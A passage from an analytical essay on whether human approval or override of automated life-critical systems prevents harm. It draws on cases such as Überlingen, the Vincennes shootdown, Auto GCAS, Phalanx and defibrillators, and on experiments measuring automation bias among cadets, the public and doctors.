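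The pilots had to choose between a machine and a human controller whose job was to keep aircraft apart and who could see both aircraft on radar, so their decision was not simple distrust of a machine. The controller didn't know that TCAS had issued any instructions, and the pilots were unaware of how far he had fallen behind events.

The machine's advice was better here, but it worked only if both crews followed it. TCAS had instructed the 757 to descend and the Tupolev to climb. Once the Tupolev's crew overrode their instruction, it became dangerous for the 757's crew to follow theirs. The German report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, says the system's design allows for only one procedure after such an instruction, which is to follow it. A pilot can still refuse, but refusing also affects the people on the other aircraft, who have no say in the decision.

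FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the international rules on responding to TCAS were ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control service, accepted that it had not run its training and safety management properly. Later rules explicitly require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller says otherwise. This change narrowed human discretion, unlike the response to the MAX, which strengthened the pilots' override.

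### What the *Vincennes* had identified

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on its way from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser's Aegis combat system combined a powerful radar with computers and displays. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. The paper uses the case to show the harm algorithm aversion can do.

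The Navy's own inquiry, published as US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), found that Aegis measured the airliner's position, speed and height correctly and recorded the right IFF reply. Aegis did not identify the aircraft, because it had no means of telling an airliner from a fighter. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that it was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The airliner replied in Mode III, which civil aircraft use, but Iranian military aircraft also used it and sometimes followed the civil air routes. An operator gave the flight its first label, "unknown-assumed enemy".

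The *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that fighters also used. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard to bring the other to bear that books and equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre. The crew's reports differed from the recorded data.

| Distance from the ship | What Aegis recorded | What people reported or did |
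|---|---|---|
| 47 nautical miles | A new track with a Mode III reply | An operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| About 34 miles | Climbing through about 6,000 feet, Mode III only | The identification supervisor reported a military reply and a possible F-14 fighter |
| About 28 miles | Climbing through about 7,000 feet | An officer called out "possible" commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it |
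| 20 miles | Climbing through about 10,000 feet | The captain held fire, though the ship had announced that it would shoot at this point |
| 15 to 10 miles | Climbing from about 11,000 to 13,000 feet | The officer tracking the aircraft reported that it was descending |
| 8 miles | 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit the airliner |

The machine reported a military reply, but the operator tied it to the wrong aircraft. He had pointed his IFF equipment at the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and didn't move it for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner flew on, the equipment kept querying the same area and probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Somebody also checked the flight schedule but couldn't find the airliner. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to poor light, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure.

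The investigators had no such explanation for the reports of a descent. The officer's console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Navy medical staff suggested that, once convinced he was watching an F-14 attack, he had unconsciously distorted the evidence to match that belief. They called this "scenario fulfillment". The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without looking at the console in front of him. The large screens the captain used could not show altitude as it changed.

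Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the threat. His ship, the *Vincennes*, had sent repeated radio warnings, but they didn't make clear which aircraft they were meant for, and the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to monitor the emergency frequency. Several people approved the attack. A superior on another ship agreed to it on condition that the *Vincennes* first warn the aircraft, an officer confirmed the order, a supervisor pressed a button to authorise firing, and Rogers turned the firing key.

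The reviewing officers disagreed about whether the airliner would have survived if the crew had relied on the data alone. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought Rogers might not have fired. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the mistakes mattered much. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have faced an aircraft marked as assumed hostile, coming straight towards them from a military airfield and ignoring every warning.

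Crowe's argument weakens the case for blaming the crew, but it doesn't show that a machine would have done better. A program that fired at any unidentified aircraft fitting his description would also have shot at the airliner. The Aegis data might only have given a calmer crew reason for doubt, but the claim that Aegis had identified the flight makes it seem that automation would have saved 290 people.

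People on a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, reached the right answer about the same aircraft in the same few minutes. Two of its crew recalled judging it to be a civilian flight of the kind sailors called a "Haj" flight. They said they had told a senior officer, who didn't remember it. The captain decided that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and was giving off no military radar signals. The comparison is imperfect, because he wasn't in a gun battle and the aircraft wasn't heading for him.

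The investigators recommended showing altitude on the large screens, making the IFF query follow its target, and training crews among simulated airliners. They recommended disciplining no one. Crist sent the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn, so the operators did not become the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran. Because the military was judging itself, readers may reasonably discount its conclusions about blame, but the altitudes and times came from the ship's tapes and are unfavourable to its own crew. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the United States had apologised and would offer the families compensation.

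### Who could approve, stop or override

| Case | Approve? | Stop? | Override? | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | No | Yes, with the cut-out switches | For a few seconds at a time, with the thumb switch | Minutes, with new commands every few seconds |
| Qantas 72 | No | No | Only after the command ended | Less than 2 seconds |
| Patriot and Tornado | Yes | Yes, by not launching | Yes, by rejecting the label | About a minute |
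| Patriot and F/A-18 | Unclear; apparently not, by Scharre's account | Unclear | Unclear | Not established |
| Überlingen | Yes, since TCAS only instructed the pilots | Yes | Yes, and one crew did | 36 seconds |
| *Vincennes* | Yes, at several stages | Yes, until launch | Yes | About 3 minutes 40 seconds |

These accidents do not show that locking operators out is safer, even though the crew with the most power over its machine killed 290 people and the Airbus crew, which had the least, landed with everyone alive. The Airbus recovered because the false command ended and the pilots regained control. The MAX crews died because their machine kept repeating its command.

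The table also leaves out what people knew. The Patriot crew and Captain Rogers could have said no, but both were mistaken about the aircraft and believed that a delay could kill their own people. Requiring a go-ahead lets someone catch an error only if they can see it. The Patriot crew had no display that showed the error, while the *Vincennes* had one on a console that the adviser didn't check.

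### Why nobody can calculate a rate from these cases

Finding out whether human approval prevents more harm than it causes would require counting the harmful actions people stopped, the harmful ones they let through, and the useful ones they blocked or delayed. Investigators usually start work after a disaster, so they see mainly the failures.

A successful override can be forgotten within a day. On the flight before Lion Air 610, the same aircraft had the same faulty sensor and pushed its nose down in the same way. That crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, used the cut-out switches and flew on to Jakarta. KNKT found that the defect log entry made afterwards was incomplete and that nobody fixed the fault. The override became widely known because the next crew died in a crash.

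The Register quotes a witness who was with a Patriot crew when a representative of Raytheon, the system's manufacturer, burst through the door shouting "Don't shoot!" This may have been a successful human veto, but it is an anecdote, and nobody knows how many similar incidents went unreported.

Accidents that machines prevent are also missing from the record, because a flight on which the computers prevented one looks like an ordinary flight. The 28 million flight hours behind the Qantas finding show that this particular fault was extremely rare, but they don't show how often the same protection stopped a pilot from stalling an aircraft.

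The US Department of Defense investigation came closest to counting decisions about whether to fire. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region issued 150 challenges. Of these, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But issuing a challenge is very different from deciding to fire, and the figures don't show how many captains considered firing and held back.

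Even a challenge could endanger aircraft. On 8 June 1988, the USS *Halyburton* repeatedly challenged an aircraft that was landing at Dubai. A British Airways pilot answered, turned as the ship directed, and almost hit another airliner. The incident is on record because Dubai's air traffic controllers formally protested.

Captain Rogers held fire at 20 miles. If he had waited a few more minutes, the airliner would have flown past, no board would have investigated, and the episode would probably have appeared in the next month's figures as another radio challenge.

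## Life-critical systems that act without asking

The US Air Force counts the F-16 fighters that it believes would have hit the ground if a computer had not taken control from the pilot and pulled up. The pilot doesn't approve this manoeuvre and may be unconscious when it happens. Other machines can also defend ships, restart hearts and shut down reactors without human approval, and the people who depend on them mostly accept this.

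### How an F-16 pulls up by itself

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out, lost their sense of which way is up, or concentrated too hard on a target. Aviators call this controlled flight into terrain. It accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed to prevent aircraft from flying into the ground. It locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects its path forward and compares that path with the ground ahead. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

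The Air Force had tried warnings first. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) traces the system's 30-year development and reports that an official review in 2005–06 found the rate of these crashes unchanged despite many ground-warning systems. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. Pilots also switched the warnings off because so many were false, even though the warnings left every decision to them.

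### Why it waits until the last moment

To find out how early the system could act without annoying pilots, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up by hand when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Earlier efforts had looked for a minimum height, but the researchers found that time worked better. Pilots would tolerate an automatic recovery that began up to 1.5 seconds before the last moment a hard pull-up could still clear the ground. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 375 metres in that time.

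Even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to start a proper recovery, so a useful warning would have to come at least half a second earlier than pilots will tolerate. Niedober and colleagues concluded that nobody could design a warning system free of nuisance alarms, and that the recovery had to be automatic. Asking for approval would also fail, because the pilot would need 2 seconds to answer and have only 1.5.

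The designers' first aim was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but ranking it last makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, found that avoiding false alarms was the main source of test pilots' trust. It also helped that the pull-up was the one pilots had learned in training.

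### What the pilot can still do

Besides the off switch, the system has an override, according to a Defence Blog article that quotes the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Two arrowheads on the display in front of the pilot also warn of a possible collision. They move towards each other and meet when the automatic pull-up begins, so an alert pilot can pull up first.

None of this helps a pilot who has blacked out, so the human is out of the loop when the system is most valuable. An alert pilot is barely on the loop, because 1.5 seconds is too short for most people to notice a mistaken pull-up and prevent it, though they could presumably cut it short.

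### Aircraft and pilots saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, when the Air Force began fitting it to F-16s. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page has a date, so the higher figures may be newer.

Air Force Magazine reported that the system saved two pilots within four months of entering service. One was diving steeply to strafe a target when the computer pulled the aircraft up a split second before it would have hit the ground. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes another case, in which a trainee from an allied country passed out under high g-forces. The trainee could not have recovered without help. The strafing pilot might have pulled up in time, but that seems unlikely with so little margin.

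The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. That figure comes from design and testing based on past accidents, not from use in service. Neither figure includes needless pull-ups, which a complete record would also count.

The armed forces have been convinced enough by the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to extend it to more aircraft. The F-35 received it in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

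### What pilots thought of it, before and after

Before the system entered service, researchers interviewed and surveyed 15 test pilots who had flown with it. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues report that most of the pilots chose level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale as the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with in this system. At that level, the computer acts and then informs the person. Niedober and colleagues put the share at 65% of the pilots and 80% of 15 engineers who worked on the system.

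Eleven of the pilots also marked on a graph how their trust compared with the system's actual capabilities. They generally trusted it too little at first and ended close to the right level, though still slightly sceptical. The researchers call this scepticism healthy, and test pilots learn to think that way.

Some of the pilots worried about trusting the system too much. Three of the 15 said having it would change the way they flew, and one already felt more comfortable flying lower. If enough pilots use a safety margin this way, the system will save fewer lives than its designers expect. The main objection to the arrowheads was also that pilots could use them to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Others thought the system would be good for their colleagues but that they themselves were too skilled to need it.

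Koltai and colleagues warn that people who help develop a system may be biased in its favour. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) reports a later survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, who had not helped develop the system. It found a strong relationship between how useful the pilots thought the system was and how much they used it. They may have used it because they found it useful, or they may have come to value it through use. Only about 12% had experienced an automatic pull-up, so most based their trust or distrust on training and other pilots' stories.

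Experienced pilots in the two studies did not refuse the system just because it acted without their approval. The studies can't show whether trust rose after 2014, because they used different pilots and different questions.

Pilots may be less accepting of similar technology in general. The 13 pilots interviewed in *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* disagreed widely about equipment that would intervene when a pilot became disoriented. One thought that pilots of light aircraft would welcome it more than military pilots, because light aircraft have no ejection seats.

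### An emergency landing the pilots chose not to stop

Garmin's Autoland is a similar civil system with much more time to act. If a pilot stops responding, or somebody presses a button, the system picks an airport, contacts air traffic control and lands the aircraft. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counts only one recorded activation in a real emergency.

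On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. BNT's *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет* reports that Autoland switched itself on, and that the pilots put on their oxygen masks and decided to leave it running. The aircraft announced to the control tower that it was 19 minutes from the runway. According to the operating company, quoted in SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*, the pilots were ready to take over if anything went wrong.

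The pilots had plenty of time and a working way to fly the landing themselves, but they let the machine continue. This is good evidence that pilots can want a veto without wanting to use it, though one landing is little evidence of how reliable the machine is.

### Ships' guns in automatic mode

Phalanx, the naval version of C-RAM's gun, is a warship's last defence against missiles. The crew can set it to fire only when someone presses a button. In automatic mode it searches, tracks and fires without approval, using its radar to follow its own bullets and correct its aim. The crew can still order it to hold fire. The gun has no way to check whether an aircraft is friendly and classifies threats mainly by speed and direction, so the crew's choice of when to use automatic mode is the most important safeguard.

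A ship's crew might let its defences fire without human approval because a low-flying missile leaves little time to decide. A radar 10 metres above the sea can't detect a missile flying 3 metres above the waves until it is about 20 kilometres away, because the curve of the Earth hides it. The missile then arrives in about 67 seconds at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, or in about 22 seconds at 900 metres a second.

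Suppose the gun needs the last 2 kilometres of the missile's flight to shoot it down, the radar and computer take 8 seconds to identify the target, and a person takes 15 seconds to read the screen, check for friendly aircraft and approve. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real ship.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time from 20 km | 67 s | 22 s |
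| Minus the last 2 km, for interception | 7 s | 2 s |
| Minus tracking | 8 s | 8 s |
| Left for a decision | 52 s | 12 s |
| Minus a 15-second human decision | 15 s | 15 s |
| Time to spare | 37 s | 3 s too late |

On these assumptions, there is ample time for a crew to approve a shot at the slow missile, but not at anything faster than about 780 metres a second. A crew could approve a shot at a fast missile in 5 seconds, but they would have little time to check anything.

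The time a person has to approve a shot depends on the number of missiles and the detection range, as well as on missile speed. If four slow missiles arrive together and one person has to approve each shot separately, the first three approvals take 45 seconds and the fourth comes too late. If the radar first picks up a slow missile at 5 kilometres, perhaps because of clutter from the waves, the person has 2 seconds. "There is no time to ask" is therefore true of only some attacks, and a navy that relies on this argument should say which ones it means. Having time doesn't guarantee a good decision, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

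Leaving automatic mode off can also get people killed. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun might have shot the missiles down in automatic mode, but it was on standby.

The Phalanx gun has hit friendly ships. In 1989 the USS *El Paso* used one to shoot down a target drone in an exercise. The gun fired again as the drone fell, and its bullets struck the USS *Iwo Jima* and killed an officer. During the 1991 Gulf War, a frigate's Phalanx in automatic mode fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released as a decoy, and hit the battleship. Navies kept the gun after both accidents, so sailors evidently don't require a life-critical machine to be free of fatal errors, at least when the alternative is facing missiles without it.

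### Defibrillators with and without a button

A heart in ventricular fibrillation quivers and stops pumping, and the patient usually loses consciousness within seconds. An implanted defibrillator detects the rhythm and gives a shock without anyone's approval. The patient consents beforehand by agreeing to the operation, and can later have a clinician turn the shocks off. In MADIT-II, a trial of 1,232 people with hearts damaged by a heart attack, 14.2% of those with the implant died over an average of 20 months, compared with 19.8% of those without.

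Implants also give unnecessary shocks, which are painful and may do harm. MADIT-RIT, a trial of 1,500 patients published in 2012, tested two ways of making the devices intervene less often. One group's implants treated only very fast rhythms, and another's waited longer before acting. Both changes cut unnecessary treatment by more than three-quarters. Deaths fell by 55% in the first group and by 44% in the second, though the second result could have been chance (p = 0.06). As with the F-16, the designers improved the machine by making it act less readily, without adding a person to the decision.

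Most external defibrillators, the kind on the walls of railway stations, are not fully automatic, and a rescuer must press a button to deliver the shock. The machine analyses the heart rhythm, which few bystanders could do, but it can't detect whether anyone is touching the patient, so the rescuer checks that before pressing the button.

Waiting for a rescuer to approve the shock does little harm if the rescuer is quick. The chance of survival falls by roughly a tenth for each minute without a shock, so a 5-second pause reduces it by less than 1%. Longer hesitation is more harmful. In a 2011 study of cardiac arrests outside hospital, Cheskes and colleagues found that patients whose chest compressions stopped for 20 seconds or more before a shock had about half the odds of survival of those with a pause under 10 seconds. The study was observational, so the longer pauses may partly reflect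 harder cases.

The little evidence available does not show that requiring a rescuer to press a button makes a defibrillator's shock safer for bystanders. The European Resuscitation Council's 2010 guidelines describe two simulations with dummies. In one, untrained nursing students made fewer safety errors with a fully automatic defibrillator than with one that had a button. In the other, removing the button did not make untrained rescuers less safe. The council noted that there were no data from real patients. The button may distract rescuers from checking whether anyone is touching the patient, though this is a guess.

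A third type of defibrillator, worn as a vest, lets the patient veto a shock. It sounds an alarm first, and a patient who is still conscious can hold down buttons to prevent the shock. If the patient collapses and lets go, the vest gives the shock. This works because failing to respond is a sign that the patient needs treatment. It wouldn't work for a weapon, because the operator may fail to respond for reasons that have nothing to do with the target.

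### Reactors that shut themselves down

A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts it down if measurements such as pressure or power pass set limits, typically when at least two of several sensors detect the problem. In many designs, the control rods fall into the core under their own weight once the current to the magnets holding them is cut. Operators can start a shutdown but can't stop an automatic one under way. The main consequence of a false alarm is some lost electricity generation for the owner.

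Operators can still interfere after an automatic system has acted. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor shut down and the emergency pumps started automatically. The operators misread the state of the cooling system and cut back the flow of water, which helped to turn a fault into a partial meltdown. But at the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, the automatic shutdown failed, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. It therefore makes sense to let operators start a shutdown but not cancel one.

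### What the accepted systems have in common

Several features might explain why people accept these systems.

| System | Only seconds to act? | Who decided beforehand | Can someone override it? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Yes | The Air Force, and the pilot who leaves it on | Yes, if conscious | In service since 2014 |
| Autoland | No | The owner who bought it | Yes | One real emergency |
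| Phalanx in automatic mode | Often | The crew | Yes, if quick enough | Decades, with fatal accidents |
| Implanted defibrillator | Yes | The patient | Not after collapsing | Decades, with large trials |
| Fully automatic external defibrillator | No, a rescuer could press a button | The rescuer who attaches the pads | Briefly, during the warning | Few data from real use |
| Reactor shutdown | Often | Designers and regulators | No | Decades |

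People can accept a life-critical system that acts without asking even when there is time to ask. Autoland had 19 minutes. They can also accept one they are unable to override, since reactor operators have no working override and unconscious patients can't use one. The system doesn't need a long record either, because two pilots left Autoland on when it had never landed an aircraft in a real emergency.

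In every case, the task is narrow, somebody decided beforehand to use the system, and its purpose is to protect people from an immediate danger. These conditions aren't sufficient. Boeing's MCAS had a narrow, protective task, but pilots were furious about it because Boeing had decided to use it without telling them, and the software repeated its mistake where Auto GCAS would have handed back control. The conditions are also drawn only from systems that people accepted. A fair test would include similar systems that operators refused, such as the ground warnings that pilots switched off.

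Suppose a munition searches a valley for enemy trucks and attacks any it finds. An officer can decide beforehand to release it, the crew may be able to call it off while the radio link works, and it could build up a track record over time. But its task is much broader, because trucks vary and so do the people in and around them. It usually doesn't have to act within seconds, because the attacker can often wait. Its purpose also isn't protective in the same sense. Destroying the trucks today may protect the army's soldiers tomorrow, but almost any attack could be called defensive on that basis.

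The greater difference is in who bears the risk. The F-16 pilot and the heart patient give up control to a machine designed to save them, and the harm from a mistaken pull-up or shock also falls mainly on them. A Phalanx protects the sailors on its own ship but can kill people on another ship or in a friendly aircraft. With the truck-hunting munition, almost all the danger of a mistake falls on strangers who never agreed to it. A pilot's willingness to leave Auto GCAS on is therefore weak evidence that he would release that munition.

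## Experiments on whether human approval catches errors

An army could require a person to approve each truck before a munition attacks it. The rule would protect bystanders only if the person refuses when the machine picks the wrong truck. Researchers have come close to measuring whether people refuse by giving them a mix of right and wrong advice and recording who follows it.

### Errors prevented and good decisions blocked

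In a hypothetical example, a machine recommends 1,000 attacks, and 100 of the recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 30% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones stops 30 wrong attacks, lets 70 through and blocks 45 right ones. This reviewer is six times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, but still rejects more right ones than wrong ones because there are nine times as many right ones.

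Whether the review is worth having depends on how bad a wrong attack is compared with blocking a correct one. The last column gives the break-even point, assuming the reviewer always rejects 5% of correct recommendations.

| Wrong recommendations rejected | Wrong attacks prevented | Wrong attacks left | Right attacks blocked | Review pays if a wrong attack is more than this many times as bad as a blocked right one |
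|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 95 | 45 | 9 |
| 30% | 30 | 70 | 45 | 1.5 |
| 45% | 45 | 55 | 45 | 1 |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 45 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 45 | 0.5 |

The reviewer in the top row rejects right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, which is no better than choosing at random. That reviewer is worth having only if a wrong attack is more than nine times as bad as blocking a right one. But then the 100 wrong attacks outweigh the 900 right ones, and the army would do better to switch the machine off.

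If a C-RAM crew blocks a correct shot, a shell lands on the base, so blocking a correct shot may be about as bad as allowing a wrong one. On these numbers, review then helps only if the crew catches more than 45% of the errors. With the trucks, killing a family is far worse than letting one truck go. An army that considers killing a family 50 times as bad should not use this machine alone or with the reviewer who catches 30%, since even with that reviewer, 855 good attacks would not make up for 70 bad ones. It could use the machine with the reviewer who catches 90%.

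A better machine makes the same reviewer less useful. If only 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, a reviewer who catches 30% of errors prevents three bad attacks and blocks about 50 good ones. The reviewer may also get worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The table also leaves out the harm caused by delay, which may be the greatest harm for an air-defence gun.

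### Identifying aircraft at West Point

In May 2025, 236 of 529 invited cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or an enemy. They had a guide to the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or fully hidden.

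After each answer, a "team member" offered an opinion in all but one of the nine conditions, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets read either that it had been extensively tested and trained or that it was still being tested and trained. Its opinion was right or wrong at random.

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. These participants came from nine countries, and all were aged 25 or under and had some university education. The researchers looked for errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the advice against the guide.

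| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch to the AI's right answer | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The rates of wrongful refusal, which the paper calls algorithm aversion, were almost the same.

But the percentages seem to have the wrong denominator. If 702 people play five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions involve an AI, about 1,560 rounds should involve an AI, which is close to the table's total of 1,592. The totals therefore appear to include rounds with correct advice, in which nobody could have followed wrong advice. A regression in the same paper uses only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for other differences between the groups. Its estimates of wrongful switching are 18.2% for the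 public and 8.3% for the cadets. There is still a gap between the groups, but both rates are about twice those in the table.

The refusal figures have a worse problem, because most of the people counted as refusing correct advice had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Otherwise, if about half the rounds had correct advice, 718 refusals out of roughly 800 would mean that the public rejected it nine times in ten. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Their finding that refusing good advice was far more common than accepting bad advice is therefore unreliable, and the 45% cannot be used to estimate how many good recommendations a reviewer would block.

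The cadets' wrongful switching rate was 8.3%, but they caught fewer than the other 91.7% of errors, because some had already misidentified the aircraft and the wrong advice merely agreed with them. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, compared with about 50% for guessing. If those rates carried over to the easier rounds, the cadets would have ended with the right answer in about 69% of the rounds with wrong advice (77 minus 8), and the public in about 34% (52 minus 18). These rough estimates are probably too high, because the practice rounds had no time limit. They suggest that the cadets' main advantage was in recognising aircraft, and that resisting bad advice was a smaller part of it.

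The cadets followed advice from the AI and the human analyst about equally often (6.5% and 6.1% of the time), so they weren't especially deferential to machines. They switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public responded almost equally to the two descriptions. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but it couldn't help here because the tested adviser was wrong just as often.

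### The nine-country study behind it

The public sample came from a larger experiment in which Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) gave the aircraft task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Four were European (Britain, France, Sweden and Russia) and three East Asian (China, Japan and South Korea), and the other two were Australia and the United States. Overall, people changed their answer after 23% of the opinions they received.

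Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They scored participants on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it, and estimated how often people at each level would switch their answers after AI advice. The estimated rate was 20% at the lowest scores, peaked at 25% in between, and fell to 16% at the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

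The curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. Few respondents were at the top end. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of some 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

In the West Point regression, a person's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, which is evidence against the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets also differed from the public sample in other ways. More of them were men (72%, against 43%), they answered three years later, and they had volunteered for a small amount of course credit.

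Cadets are also not yet officers. Nobody's life depended on their answers, they weren't tired after a night shift, and they had no commander waiting for a decision. The experiment tested only one kind of error, acting on a wrong recommendation. A reviewer can also miss a danger that the machine did not flag.

### A robot that disagreed at random

People deferred far more in the experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). After a reminder that mistakes could kill children, participants imagined controlling an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried.

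After participants identified a target, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. It had told them beforehand that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. They then identified the target again and chose whether to fire a missile.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to kill or spare when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
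| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the laboratory, it made no difference whether people met a life-sized humanoid or a projection of it. Online, even a plain machine that displayed its assessment in a text box led people to change their identifications 65.1% of the time.

These percentages count only disagreements, so they aren't directly comparable with the West Point rates. On the same rough assumption about practice accuracy, wrong advice changed about 11% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the public's. The remaining difference is probably largely because the cadets had a guide to check against, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol shown for less than a second. Their average confidence in their first answers was about 55 out of 100, and the less confident they were, the more readily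 they switched.

Switching was partly reasonable, because the online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves and got no feedback on either's performance. But the robot disagreed with them half the time, which should have made them suspect that they or the robot were guessing. Holbrook and colleagues note that their task does not resemble real military targeting, and they recommend repeating it with soldiers, police and emergency medical staff.

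The online experiment confirmed the laboratory result, but no independent team seems to have published a direct replication. In *Robots in the moral loop*, by contrast, participants often doubted that a robot could give moral advice at all, and none described following the advice blindly. But they were explaining their own choices, and people may not notice how much an adviser has influenced them. They were also making moral judgments, on which many people think machines have no authority, while Holbrook's participants were recalling what they had seen.

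### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

Trials with clinicians are a better test in one respect, because the participants are doing their own job. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

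Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, doctors scored about 28 points lower on those. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better with no advice.

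An earlier experiment with radiologists found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still rated more than half the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

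Both studies again compare bad advice with good. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* mentions a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below a baseline without advice.

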